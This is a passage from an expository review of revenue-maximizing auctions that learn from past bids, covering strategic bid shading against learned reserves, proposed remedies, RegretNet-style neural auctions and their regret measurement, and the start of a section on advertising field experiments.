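Kanoria and Nazerzadeh work out a larger deviation, in which the bidder reports 0.378 for every value between 0.378 and 0.667. The reserve falls to 0.378 and the bidder's average gain rises from 0.083 to 0.109. Revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.383, so the seller loses about 40 percent of the benefit of having a reserve.

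### When every bidder chooses what to teach

Tang and Zeng (2016), in *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, let all bidders manipulate the data. Each bidder picks a distribution to imitate and bids as if their values came from it. The seller then runs Myerson's auction for the distributions inferred from the bids. Tang and Zeng leave out the learning process and look for an equilibrium, in which no bidder would gain by imitating a different distribution.

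For two bidders with uniform values, in one equilibrium a bidder with value v bids 1/4 + v/4, as if values were uniform between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller computes a virtual value of v/2 from this bid. The item always goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller earns 1/3 on average instead of 5/12, and each bidder gains 1/6 instead of 1/12.

In a first-price auction, these bidders would also bid v/2. This is because the highest virtual value wins in Myerson's auction, and the winner pays, on average, their virtual value. A bidder who can choose which distribution to imitate can therefore choose a virtual value for each true value, just as they would choose a bid in a first-price auction. Tang and Zeng proved that the two games are equivalent even when bidders have different distributions. A seller who carefully estimates each bidder's distribution therefore earns the same revenue as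 in an ordinary first-price auction.

The seller does worse if one bidder is strategic and the other is honest. The strategic bidder does best by bidding almost nothing every time. The seller concludes that this bidder is very weak and handicaps the honest one, who now wins only with a value above about 0.5. The strategic bidder gets the item the other half of the time, almost for free, and gains 1/4. Revenue falls to about 1/4. Myerson's handicaps were meant to make strong bidders pay more, but when they depend on past bids, a bidder can gain by looking weak.

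A simpler auction that only sets each bidder's reserve from that bidder's own bids does no better in Tang and Zeng's model. If bidders share a regular distribution and can imitate only regular ones, this auction earns the same revenue in the symmetric equilibrium as a second-price auction with no reserve. If they can imitate any distribution, there is generally no symmetric equilibrium. Bidders gain nothing from imitation in a second-price auction with no reserve, because its rules do not depend on the distribution.

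The model assumes that bidders are patient, know one another's distributions, and can keep up an imitation long enough to convince the seller. Real bidders may find it hard to work out such a strategy, but they can use software to look for profitable ones.

### Software that learns to shade

In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019) trained a small neural network to turn one bidder's values into bids. The bidder knew how the seller would use the bids, and all its rivals bid their true values. The table shows how much more the bidder gained than it would have by bidding truthfully, when everyone's values were drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

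| Auction the seller computes from bids | Two bidders | Four bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, only the highest bidder can win | +50% | +14% |
| Second-price, bidders below their reserves removed first | +73% | +19% |
| Second-price with a multiplier for each bidder's bids | +60% | +52% |
| Myerson's auction | +113% | +67% |

With more bidders, competing bids set the price more often, so the reserve matters less. The last two auctions remain easy to exploit with four bidders because they also use the bid distributions to decide who wins.

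One strategy in the same paper raises some bids instead of lowering them. Suppose a bidder with uniform values is honest above 0.5 but bids 0.25/(1 − v) when the value v is lower, so that a value of 0 leads to a bid of 0.25. Based on these bids, every reserve between 0.25 and 0.5 earns the same from this bidder. If the seller picks the lowest, which the bidder can encourage by adjusting the bids slightly, the bidder sometimes wins at a loss but often pays less when the value is higher. Against one honest rival, the bidder's average gain rises from 0.083 to 0.132. The seller still earns 0.417 despite the manipulation, because the extra sales make up for the lower reserve.

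A bidder can search for a better strategy without knowing the seller's method. In *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues, 2021), the seller trains a neural network on past bids to serve as the auction, using RegretNet when there are two items. The bidder bids their values multiplied by a factor drawn at random around a current guess, then measures their gain after the seller retrains. After several tries, they move the guess toward the factors that worked best. A more flexible version adjusts three numbers that describe how bids depend on values.

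| Simulated setting | Bidder's gain, honest → learned | Revenue, honest → learned | Revenue with no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, two bidders, uniform, one factor | 0.083 → 0.169 | 0.417 → 0.304 | 0.33 |
| One item, two bidders, uniform, three numbers | 0.083 → 0.181 | 0.417 → 0.368 | 0.33 |
| One item, four bidders, uniform, one factor | 0.040 → 0.064 | 0.612 → 0.570 | 0.60 |
| Two items, two bidders, uniform | 0.149 → 0.306 | 0.882 → 0.696 | 0.67 |
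| Two items, two bidders, exponential | 0.504 → 0.574 | 1.481 → 1.443 | 1.00 |
| Two items, three bidders, exponential | 0.249 → 0.294 | 1.804 → 1.801 | 1.67 |

In the first and third rows, a single strategic bidder reduces revenue below what the seller would earn with no reserve. With exponential values, the seller loses much less and still earns far more than without a learned auction. Both the bidder and the seller do better with the more flexible strategy in the second row than with the strategy in the first.

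RegretNet's training keeps ex post regret low, but ex post regret measures only what a bidder could gain by misreporting to an auction that has already been trained. It doesn't include what the bidder could gain by changing the data used to train the next one. The simulations favor the bidder in some ways, because all the rivals stay honest and the seller keeps retraining while the bidder tries one strategy after another. A real bidder would lose items during those trials and have to wait for the seller to respond.

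### Setting each bidder's reserve from other bidders' bids

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's remedy is to compute a separate reserve for each bidder using only the other bidders' past bids, so no bidder can lower their own reserve.

A bidder could still profit by raising a rival's reserve. Suppose two bidders have uniform values and the seller removes anyone who bids below their reserve before choosing a winner. A bidder could report 1 whenever their value is above 0.5, leading the seller to set the rival's reserve at 1. With the rival removed, the bidder could buy at 0.5 and gain 0.125 on average instead of 0.083. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh therefore let only the highest bidder win. If that bidder bids below their reserve, nobody gets the item, so a bidder gains nothing by raising a rival's reserve.

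Under these two rules, honest bidding is best after any history if the other bidders are honest from then on. If all values come from one distribution with a monotone hazard rate, a record of about 1/ε² auctions, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to earn a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue. The method needs at least two bidders, so it does not apply to a single buyer.

It also works well only when bidders are alike. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that the lost revenue grows at most with the square of the difference between bidders' virtual values, so small differences do little harm. If one bidder's values are uniform on [0,1] and the other's on [0.1,1.1], the seller loses less than 1 percent. But with the earlier bidders A and B, whose values go up to 100 and 200, each gets the reserve suited to the other. The seller then earns 41.7, the same as with no reserve and 35 percent less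 than the optimum. Nedelec and colleagues (2021) object that a good reserve is worth the most in a market with one dominant bidder.

A third problem arises when something the seller can't see affects all the bidders' values at once. In the earlier example of two bidders who always have the same value, the seller uses each bidder's record to set a reserve of 0.5 for the other, which lowers average revenue from 0.5 to 0.375. Bidders still lose nothing by bidding honestly.

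The problem is manageable if the seller can see the shared factor. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh let values depend on recorded features of each item, such as where an advertisement will appear. The seller estimates the effect of these features from the other bidders' bids, adjusts old bids to match the new item, and lowers the reserve slightly in case the adjustment is wrong.

Incentives also fail when bidders share uncertainty about the value of the item itself, such as the oil under a tract of land. Rivals may learn from a bidder's past bids, so a low bid today can make them more pessimistic about a similar tract tomorrow. A rule that excludes a bidder's bids only when setting that bidder's own reserve price does not prevent this.

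### Making each bid matter less

A seller who wants one reserve for everybody can try to collect so many bids that no single bidder has much influence. With few bids, one can matter a lot. In the earlier example with values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the price falls from 0.6 to 0.3 if the bidder with 0.9 reports 0.3 instead. With a thousand bidders at each value, one such report would not change the price. One bid can change the price a lot only if two very different prices would have earned almost the same revenue on the recorded bids.

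In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues measured a bidder's influence as the largest fraction by which the bidder could lower the price by changing m of the N recorded bids. When the distribution of values has a monotone hazard rate, the average of this fraction is at most of order m(log N)³/√N. When values lie between 1 and a known limit D, the bound shrinks more slowly as N grows, in proportion to (log N)²/N^(1/3) for fixed m and D. Both results use the guarded version of empirical revenue maximization.

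They apply the result to a seller who first runs second-price auctions with no reserve, then uses those bids to set one reserve for all later auctions. Bids in the second phase don't affect the reserve, so bidders do best to bid honestly. In the first phase, a bidder can gain by shading their bids, but by at most the number of later auctions they will enter, times D, times the fraction by which they can lower the price. Unlike Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's method, this one allows auctions with a single bidder, as long as many different bidders contribute to the record.

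These bounds show that influence eventually disappears, but not that it is small in a typical market. Even with m = 1 and a constant of 1, the first formula falls below 1 only after about 25 million bids. The theorem also requires m to be much smaller than √N, so a longer record does not help if one advertiser always supplies a tenth of the bids. Pooling many kinds of items makes each bidder's share smaller, but Kanoria and Nazerzadeh warn that the resulting reserve may not suit any of those items.

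The seller can also limit bidders' influence by adding random noise when computing prices. *Differential privacy* is a way of choosing the noise so that changing one input changes the probability of any result by at most a small percentage. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (2018) uses differential privacy techniques to limit how much a bid in one round can affect the bidder's gains in later rounds, including through what rivals learn from the bid.

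For example, suppose one bid can change the probability of any future outcome by at most 0.01 percent, and an honest bidder expects to gain 50 in total from future auctions. Shading that bid can add at most 0.005 to the total. If the rival's value is uniform on [0,1], bidding s below one's value costs s²/2 on average today, so the bidder has no reason to shade by more than 0.1. Even such a strict limit therefore guarantees only roughly honest bidding. A bidder who changes a hundred bids at once has about a hundred times as much influence. The noise also makes the seller's prices less accurate. Deng and colleagues add that the methods of this kind they reviewed require bounded values, while their own results also cover unbounded values with a monotone hazard rate.

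### Counting on impatience

Shading lowers a bidder's profit now and raises it later, so a bidder who cares little about the future will shade less. Suppose the seller offers the lone uniform buyer random prices between 0 and 1 for a month, then charges the best price according to the buyer's reports for the next month. A buyer who cared equally about both months would gain more by reporting 0 throughout the first month and getting the item free in the second than by reporting honestly. If the second month's gains count only a tenth as much, and the buyer multiplies every value by the same factor, the best report is about 8 percent below the true value. The seller then charges 0.46 instead of 0.5.

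Impatience therefore reduces shading but does not eliminate it. A seller has no guarantee of learning from a fully patient buyer. Nedelec and colleagues cite a proof by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed that the seller's total loss must then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Some evidence suggests that real bidders are impatient. Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, estimated that the vast majority of advertisers in a large Asian app store gave no weight to future gains. However, that platform was learning how often users installed each advertised app, not what reserve price to set. The same advertisers might look ahead if the platform used their bids to set reserve prices.

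### Asking bidders for their distributions

The seller could ask bidders for their distributions instead of inferring them from bids. In *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (Deng, Guan and colleagues, 2025), each bidder reports a distribution before learning their values and commits to bidding in line with it. The seller runs a second-price auction and charges each bidder an entry fee that depends only on the distributions the others reported. If the reports imply that a bidder would gain less than the fee, the seller excludes that bidder but still uses their bids to set the others' prices. A bidder therefore can't lower their own fee by lying and gains nothing by getting a rival excluded.

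If the seller knows that all bidders have the same distribution, but not which one, this method can extract the whole surplus. Two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 each expect to gain 1/6 from a second-price auction, so the seller can use each bidder's report to set the other's fee at 1/6. The two fees and the auction's revenue of 1/3 add up to 2/3, the average of the higher value. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh proposed a similar fee based on rivals' past bids, but under it honesty is only approximately the best strategy for bidders.

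When bidders' distributions may differ, one bidder's report says much less about what another can afford. The seller then sets each fee at a random fraction of the highest value expected among the other bidders. For n bidders and any K of at least 1, the mechanism earns at least the smaller of these two amounts:

- the greatest possible average surplus, divided by 24(K + log₂ n)
- 2^K times the revenue of a second-price auction with no reserve

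For two uniform bidders and K = 1, the first amount is only about 0.014, compared with 0.333 from a second-price auction. The guarantee is useful mainly where competition between bidders yields a tiny part of the surplus, for example when one bidder's values are thousands of times higher than everyone else's. Deng, Guan and colleagues prove that no mechanism in which honest reporting is optimal can improve on this kind of guarantee by more than a constant factor.

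The fee also brings back the participation problem from Crémer and McLean's auction. Bidders pay it even when they lose, so they gain from taking part only on average. Suppose demand then falls for outside reasons and both uniform bidders' values halve. Each now gains an average of only 1/12 from the auction but still owes a fee of 1/6, so both would rather leave unless the seller lets them report again.

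### Sellers who exploit bidders' software

Learning can also make bidders vulnerable. Many automated bidding tools use *no-regret* algorithms, which do about as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have done. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues. A seller who knows that a bidder uses one of several common no-regret algorithms can keep changing the auction so that the bidder gains almost nothing. Even in a first-price auction, the seller can earn more than Myerson's optimal revenue by changing only the reserve.

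Myerson's limit applies to bidders who respond optimally to the auction they face, but these algorithms respond to past auctions. Zhao shows how to restore the limit by changing what the algorithm learns. The bidder's software assigns a share of the bidder's value distribution to each possible bid, always matching higher values with higher bids. It then adjusts these shares according to how a small change in each would have affected the bidder's average gain. If all bidders do this with any no-regret algorithm, the seller's average revenue per auction cannot stay above Myerson's optimum in the long run.

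This holds even if the seller changes the rules every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. But the theorem assumes that each bidder's values keep coming from the same distribution, and the software needs that distribution to assign the shares. The bidder therefore also depends on a prior, and the software's bids could be wrong if the bidder's values change unnoticed.

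## Computer experiments: neural networks trained as auctions

There is no formula like Myerson's for auctions of several items, but a designer can represent the auction as a neural network, simulate bidders and adjust the network to maximize revenue. Dütting and colleagues started this line of work with RegretNet. Honest bidding is only approximately optimal in RegretNet, so a change in the distribution of values can affect bidders' incentives as well as revenue. Some other networks are designed so that honest bidding is optimal, which usually makes them less flexible.

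### How RegretNet works

A RegretNet auction consists of two networks, which both receive every bidder's reported value for every item. The *allocation network* outputs, for each item, the probability that each bidder gets it and the probability that it stays unsold. The *payment network* outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of their allocation's expected value, calculated from their reported values. This design ensures that an honest bidder never pays more than their expected value, however poorly the networks are trained, but it doesn't ensure that bidders do best by reporting honestly.

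Suppose one item always goes to the highest bidder and the payment fraction is always 1, so the winner pays their full report. If two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] report honestly, this earns 2/3 on average, compared with 5/12 from Myerson's auction. But a bidder with value 0.8 who faces a report of 0.5 pays 0.8 and gains nothing, while a report just above 0.5 would have gained almost 0.3. That 0.3 is the bidder's *ex post regret*, the most they could have gained by misreporting, given the other reports. In the first section's notation, a bidder's average regret is

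E[max_b u(b, w) − u(v, w)]

where E is now the average over everyone's values. In the example, the two bidders' average regrets add up to 1/3.

Regret is never negative, because the honest report is one of the reports a bidder can choose. If average regret is exactly zero under a prior that covers every combination of values, the auction is DSIC. RegretNet aims for an average close to zero by repeating these steps:

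1. Draw a batch of 128 sets of values from the prior.
2. For each bidder in each set, search for a profitable lie. The program starts from some misreport and changes it 25 times, each time in the direction that raises the bidder's gain fastest.
3. Compute the average revenue from honest reports and each bidder's average regret, using the lies from step 2.
4. Adjust both networks slightly to reduce the loss, which is −revenue + Σλᵢ × regretᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σregretᵢ)².
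5. After every 100 batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times that bidder's remaining regret, so that persistent regret becomes more and more costly.

If the loss in the one-item example omits its last term and uses the same λ for both bidders, charging winners their full reports has a loss of −2/3 + λ/3, while Myerson's auction has a loss of −5/12. Myerson's auction therefore has the lower loss when λ exceeds 3/4.

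Dütting and colleagues trained their networks on 640,000 simulated sets of values and tested them on 10,000 new ones. The test used a much more thorough search for lies, with 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps from each. Average regret was below 0.001 in all three settings in the table.

| Simulated setting | RegretNet's revenue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, two items, values uniform on [0,1] | 0.554 | 0.550 (optimum) |
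| One buyer, two items, values uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.734 | 9.781 (optimum) |
| Two bidders, two items, values uniform on [0,1] | 0.878 | 0.862 (best from two families of truthful auctions) |

RegretNet was also faster than an older approach, which lists every combination of values and solves for the best outcome in each. With two bidders, three items and only five levels for each value, the older approach took 69 hours. RegretNet took about nine hours without limiting values to a few levels.

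In the first row of the table, RegretNet earns slightly more than any truthful auction can. This is possible because its revenue is calculated as if bidders report their values honestly, although they could gain a little by lying. Dütting and colleagues argue that such a small regret is very unlikely to explain the larger advantage in the last row.

That is plausible, but a small average regret does not guarantee a small effect on revenue. With one buyer, a discount like Hart and Nisan's can make a nearly truthful auction fully truthful. The seller offers every outcome the network might produce at a discount of η and lets the buyer choose. If the buyer's regret was ε, the original price of the outcome they choose is at most ε/η below that of the outcome they would get by reporting honestly. An auction with honest revenue R and average regret ε therefore still earns at least (1 − η)(R − ε/η).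 With the best choice of η, this bound is (√R − √ε)². For R = 0.554 and ε = 0.001, it guarantees 0.508, which is 8 percent below the reported revenue. The true optimum is known here, and the reported revenue exceeds it by only about 1 percent. Where the optimum is unknown, a regret of 0.001 leaves more doubt about the reported revenue.

### Fresh draws from the same prior

Dütting and colleagues also proved a *generalization bound*. With high probability, average regret on new values exceeds average regret on the L training samples by at most an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L. A similar bound holds for revenue. Both bounds require the new values to come from the same distribution as the training values. The experiments meet this condition because they draw both sets of values from the same simulated distribution. The theorem gives no guarantee to a seller whose future bidders'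 values follow a different distribution.

The bound is also very loose for networks of this size. For one buyer and two items, two networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, have about 21,000 parameters in total. With 640,000 samples and a constant of 1, the main term of the bound is about 1.1 in the theorem's units, which is more than the buyer could gain by any lie. The test on 10,000 new sets of values is better evidence of low regret.

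Both kinds of evidence depend on how well the program searches for lies. The theorem compares regrets computed from the best possible lie in each case, but an experiment can use only the best lie the program finds.

### What a shift does to average regret

A low average regret can hide large regret in rare cases. Suppose two bidders have independent values for two items, uniform on [0,1], and a trained network lets a bidder gain 0.1 by lying when both bidders value the first item above 0.9, and nothing otherwise. Both values exceed 0.9 in 1 percent of auctions, so average regret is 0.001. If the first item becomes more popular and this happens in 20 percent of auctions, average regret rises to 0.02, even though the network has not changed.

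Two general bounds follow from the same reasoning:

- If no combination of values becomes more than K times as likely as before, average regret rises to at most Kε, where ε is the old average.
- If the joint distribution of values shifts by δ in total variation and no lie can gain more than H, average regret rises to at most ε + δH.

Both bounds are exact in the example if the distribution within each of the two groups of cases stays the same. The rare cases become K = 20 times as likely, so the first bound is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. The total variation shift is δ = 0.19, so with H = 0.1 the second bound is 0.001 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.02. But a seller who has not examined every case does not know that regret never exceeds 0.1. The seller can be sure only that a lie cannot gain more than both items are worth, which is 2. With H = 2, the second bound allows an average regret of 0.381.

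The bounds also weaken quickly as the auction grows. Suppose the range of values shrinks from [0,1] to [0,0.8]. With two bidders and two items there are four values, so each remaining combination becomes 1/0.8⁴ = 2.4 times as likely, and an average regret of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.0024. With three bidders and ten items there are 30 values, so the factor is about 800 and the bound allows average regret to reach 0.8. If the range instead extends beyond 1, some combinations of values had zero probability during training, so K is infinite.

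These are worst cases, and a shift can also reduce regret. To find out whether regret has risen or fallen, the seller would have to measure it again on the new values. That may be difficult, because bidders in the same auction may no longer report their values honestly if the shift has made lying more profitable.

Average ex post regret is a cautious measure of what bidders can gain by lying, because it assumes that they choose their lies after seeing everyone else's reports. A bidder who knows only how those reports are distributed usually gains less, and on average never more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the guarantee from regret penalties as empirical, holding only for the distribution of the samples. The review warns that the guarantee can also fail under a stronger search for lies.

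### Lies that the search misses

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) re-examined several auction networks, including two successors of RegretNet, and showed how much difference the search makes. ALGnet, from 2021, treats training as a game between the auction and an opponent that looks for profitable misreports.

The other is RegretFormer, which Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues built from attention layers in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022). These layers treat bidders and items the same way whatever order they are listed in, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes. The designer sets a regret budget as a share of revenue, and training automatically adjusts the penalty on regret to meet that budget. Ivanov and colleagues reported that RegretFormer consistently earned more revenue than RegretNet with the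 same regret budget.

Each network's regret was originally measured with different search settings. RegretNet's search used 1,000 starting points, 2,000 steps and a step size of 0.1. ALGnet's used 300 starting points, 300 steps and a step size of 0.001. RegretFormer's used one starting point, 1,000 steps and a step size of 0.1. You et al. applied all three searches to all three networks, for three bidders and ten items with values uniform on [0,1]. The table gives the measured regret in thousandths, including the results of You et al.'s own search.

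| Network | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ALGnet | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| RegretFormer | 10.6 | 144.0 | 5.2 | 365.8 |

Each search finds an actual lie for each case, so every number in the table is a lower limit on true regret. RegretFormer's regret appears to be 0.005 under its own settings but is at least 0.144 under ALGnet's, 28 times as high. The new search raises that lower limit to 0.366, about 71 times the original figure. The bidders, values and network were the same in all three measurements, so the increase comes from the change in the search for lies, not from distribution shift.

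None of the three older searches is best for every network. ALGnet's search finds the most regret of the three in RegretFormer but the least in RegretNet. A search that adjusts a misreport step by step to raise the bidder's utility can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one, and the number and position of these maxima differ between networks.

With 1,000 possible reports for each of ten items, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible lies in each case, too many to search exhaustively. You and colleagues therefore begin by changing the report for one item at a time, which requires only 10,000 trials per bidder. For ALGnet, the best of these lies gained 0.0022 on average, more than the 0.0016 found by ALGnet's own search, which allowed changes to all ten reports.

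Their new search then starts an ordinary search from the best report for each item, separately and in combination. For RegretFormer, it adds 240 random starting points. In ALGnet auctions small enough to search exhaustively, the new search found almost exactly the same regret as the exhaustive search. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.2 hours to match a result that otherwise required 217 hours. RegretNet's regret figure did not increase in the main comparison, which is encouraging, but a better lie could still exist.

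RegretFormer's regret casts doubt on its revenue advantage. In the auction with three bidders and ten items, it earned 6.18, compared with 5.54 for RegretNet and 5.55 for ALGnet. You et al. conclude that it probably earned more by giving up incentive compatibility. With one buyer and two items, the problem is visible without any search, because one version of RegretFormer earned 0.575 when the best truthful auction earns about 0.55.

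Training may make this problem worse. The penalty applies only to lies that the search finds during training, so a network can reduce its measured regret either by making lies unprofitable or by making profitable lies hard to find. A stricter budget does not necessarily help. With two bidders and two items, cutting the regret budget to a tenth reduced RegretFormer's reported regret from 0.0006 to 0.00004, but the new search found regret of 0.022 before the cut and 0.018 after it.

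### Networks that never reward lying

A designer can avoid measuring regret by limiting the network to rules under which honest reporting is always best. With one buyer, any fixed menu has this property. Each option on the menu sets a price and the probabilities of receiving the items, and the auction gives the buyer whichever option is best according to their report. An honest report therefore gets the buyer their favorite option.

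RochetNet, also designed by Dütting and colleagues, learns such a menu. The buyer's gain is the largest of several linear functions of their values, so it is convex. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how RochetNet uses this structure to guarantee honesty.

For two items with values uniform on [0,1], the best menu charges 0.667 for either item alone and 0.862 for both, and earns 0.549 on average. If the values become uniform on [0,0.8], the old menu earns 0.397, or 90 percent of what the best menu for the new distribution would earn. The shift reduces revenue, but reporting values truthfully remains optimal, as in any DSIC auction.

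Menus are harder to use with several bidders, because two of them may choose the same item. GemNet (2024) adjusts prices after training to prevent this. According to Guo and colleagues, it checks a grid of possible bids and covers the bids in between by relying on a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

*Affine maximizer* auctions work with any number of bidders. They give each bidder i a weight wᵢ and each possible allocation a a bonus c(a), then choose the allocation with the highest total

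Σwᵢvᵢ(a) + c(a)

where vᵢ(a) is bidder i's reported value for what they receive. Each bidder pays the amount by which their presence lowers the rest of this total, divided by their own weight. A bidder's gain is then the maximized total minus an amount they cannot influence, again divided by their weight, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy for any positive weights and any bonuses. With one item, equal weights and a bonus of 0.5 for not selling, this is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5.

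A computer can search for good weights and bonuses without creating an incentive to lie. But the best auction may be outside the family it searches. In the comparison with RegretNet, which earned 0.878, the auctions that earned 0.860 and 0.862 came from two families of this kind.

Guo and colleagues show how much revenue a seller can lose under such a restriction when values are correlated. Suppose bidder 1's value is 1 when bidder 2's is 0, and 0.5 when bidder 2's is a tiny positive amount, with both cases equally likely. The seller should use bidder 2's report to set bidder 1's price, charging 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which earns 0.75 on average.

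MyersonNet, also from Dütting and colleagues, cannot do this. It converts each bid into a score that rises with the bid and sells to the bidder with the highest score, so a higher bid from bidder 2 can never lower bidder 1's price. If bidder 1's price is 0.5 or less in the second case, it is also 0.5 or less in the first. If it is above 0.5 in the second case, the seller loses that sale. Either way, the seller earns no more than about 0.5.

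The more flexible auction depends more on the prior. If the correlation reverses, so that bidder 1's value is 0.5 when bidder 2's value is 0 and 1 when bidder 2's value is slightly positive, the two prices earn only 0.25 on average. A fixed price of 0.5 would earn 0.5 before and after the change. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy.

### Checking a network after training

Another approach is to train a less restricted network and then prove that it is truthful. With one item, this requires checking only the allocation. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if a winner who raises their bid always still wins and pays the lowest bid that would have won. Guo and colleagues use this fact to design auctions for correlated bidders in five steps:

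1. From the exact joint distribution, compute each bidder's *marginal profit*, a version of the virtual value that takes the other bidders' values into account and is never negative.
2. Train a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 nodes, to choose the bidder with the highest marginal profit. Following this rule perfectly would often make a winner lose by bidding more, but usually only in small patches of possible bids, and a small network tends to smooth these over.
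3. Search all possible bids for a winner who would lose by raising their bid. Each node outputs either its input or zero, so a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent the network exactly. If the solver proves that no such winner exists, the auction is truthful.
4. If the solver finds one, train further with a penalty for that case, start again with a new network, or raise the winner's price above every bid at which they would lose.
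5. Where a higher price would earn more given the other bids, raise the winner's price to that level.

The proof in step 3 does not use the distribution. It covers every combination of bids between 0 and 1, including those that were rare or absent in training. If values later exceed 1, the seller can treat any bid above 1 as a bid of 1, and honest bidding remains a dominant strategy.

Guo and colleagues also applied this check to RegretNet. They trained both of its networks as usual, discarded the payment network, checked the allocation network and derived the payments from it. They compared both methods with two simpler auctions. The table shows how far each auction's revenue fell below an upper limit on what any truthful auction could earn.

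| Setting | New method | Verified RegretNet | Second-price, best reserve | Myerson, ignoring correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 17 distributions | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 bidders, 10 distributions | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 bidders, 3 distributions based on real bids | 2.0% | not reported | 22% | 30% |

The 65 distributions in the full study also include some with four bidders and 12 that the researchers designed to be difficult. Two of these required the extra measures in step 4. In 100 training runs on one of them, the best run that passed the check without the extra measures earned 0.435. When runs could use the measures, the best earned 0.444. A second-price auction with the best reserve price earned 0.392.

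The verified RegretNet did less well, and with five bidders it earned less than the two simple auctions. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may need more training, since they gave it the same number of training steps as their own smaller networks and did little tuning. It also had less information, because it needs only samples, while their method needs the exact joint distribution to compute marginal profits. The 0.26 percent gap is therefore for a seller who knows the distribution, and the 2.7 percent gap is for one who has only draws from it. A seller with a short or outdated record could not expect to achieve the smaller gap.

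The results based on real bids do not test this either. For eBay, the researchers used a grid of 10,000 cells to represent just 13 pairs of bids, from 13 auctions in which the same two bidders met. With so few pairs, one bid can almost reveal the other, and an auction that uses this may be fitting coincidences. The electricity data are producers' offers to sell power, which the study treats as values for an item. In both cases, the test values came from the same fitted distributions as the training values. The results therefore show that the method can exploit a complicated distribution once the seller has specified it, but not that it would earn as much from the same bidders in their next auctions.

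Verification is also harder for larger auctions. Checking each five-bidder version of RegretNet took between 21 and 100 minutes. With several different items, a bidder can lie about many values at once, and the simple rule that a higher bid must keep winning is no longer enough.

### Training on one distribution and testing on another

The most direct way to study a distribution shift is to train a network on one distribution and test it on another. *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) does this for a related problem without payments. A supplier divides resources among agents who report how much they value and need each resource. The aim is to make the product of the agents' utilities large while giving them little reason to lie.

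Without payments, the supplier can discourage lying only by withholding some resources. The network, ExS-Net, does this by assigning a share to a fictitious agent. The researchers measured *exploitability*, defined in the same way as ex post regret. In the mismatch tests, they trained ExS-Net on three kinds of data for two agents and two resources, then tested it on honest reports.

| Training data | Exploitability | Product of utilities |
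|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.00040 | 0.0724 |
| Reports with random errors | 0.00048 | 0.0726 |
| Strategic reports | 0.00053 | 0.0701 |

The strategic reports are the lies that would have benefited each agent most under a standard allocation rule that ignores incentives. That rule has an exploitability of 0.0037, so agents gain much less by lying even under the network trained on strategic reports. Exploitability was 18 percent higher after training on random errors and 30 percent higher after training on strategic reports, but these differences are smaller than the variation Zeng and colleagues report around their results.

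The test covers only mild changes in a very small problem. The random errors move about 94 percent of values by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, and the researchers kept all training values within that range, so the network never had to handle values outside the range it was trained on. In *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) give a later network a theoretical guarantee, which depends on the distance between the training and test distributions. They also acknowledge that their search may miss the best lie, the same weakness You and colleagues found in auction networks.

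More importantly, ExS-Net has no payments. An auction network trained for revenue raises payments as far as the penalty on regret allows, and bidders often lie to pay less. The experiment cannot show how much more a bidder could save by lying once the distribution shifts, or how much revenue the seller would lose.

*Equitable Auction Design with Provable Regret Guarantees* (2025) tests auctions with payments. It runs auctions designed for one distribution on increasingly contaminated versions of it, so the assumed distribution becomes less and less accurate. With little contamination, the auction designed to maximize revenue earned more than one designed to limit a form of regret. As contamination increased, the regret-limiting auction's revenue stayed fairly stable and overtook the other's. The revenue-maximizing design is therefore better only for a seller who expects the assumed distribution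 to be nearly right.

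## Field experiments and deployed advertising auctions

The networks in the last section were tested on simulated bidders, whose values followed a distribution the researchers chose. Online advertising allows tests on real bidders, because a company that runs millions of auctions a day can change the reserve price, which the industry often calls the *floor*, in a random subset of them and compare the revenue. The best-documented experiments concern reserve prices.

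### Yahoo's search auctions

When someone searches for "divorce lawyer", a search engine auctions the advertising positions beside the results. In 2008, Yahoo used a *generalized second-price auction*, in which higher bidders get better positions and each pays roughly the next-highest bid for every click. Yahoo's reserve price, the minimum charge per click, was 10 cents for every keyword, however valuable. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) describes what happened when Yahoo set a separate reserve price for each keyword instead.

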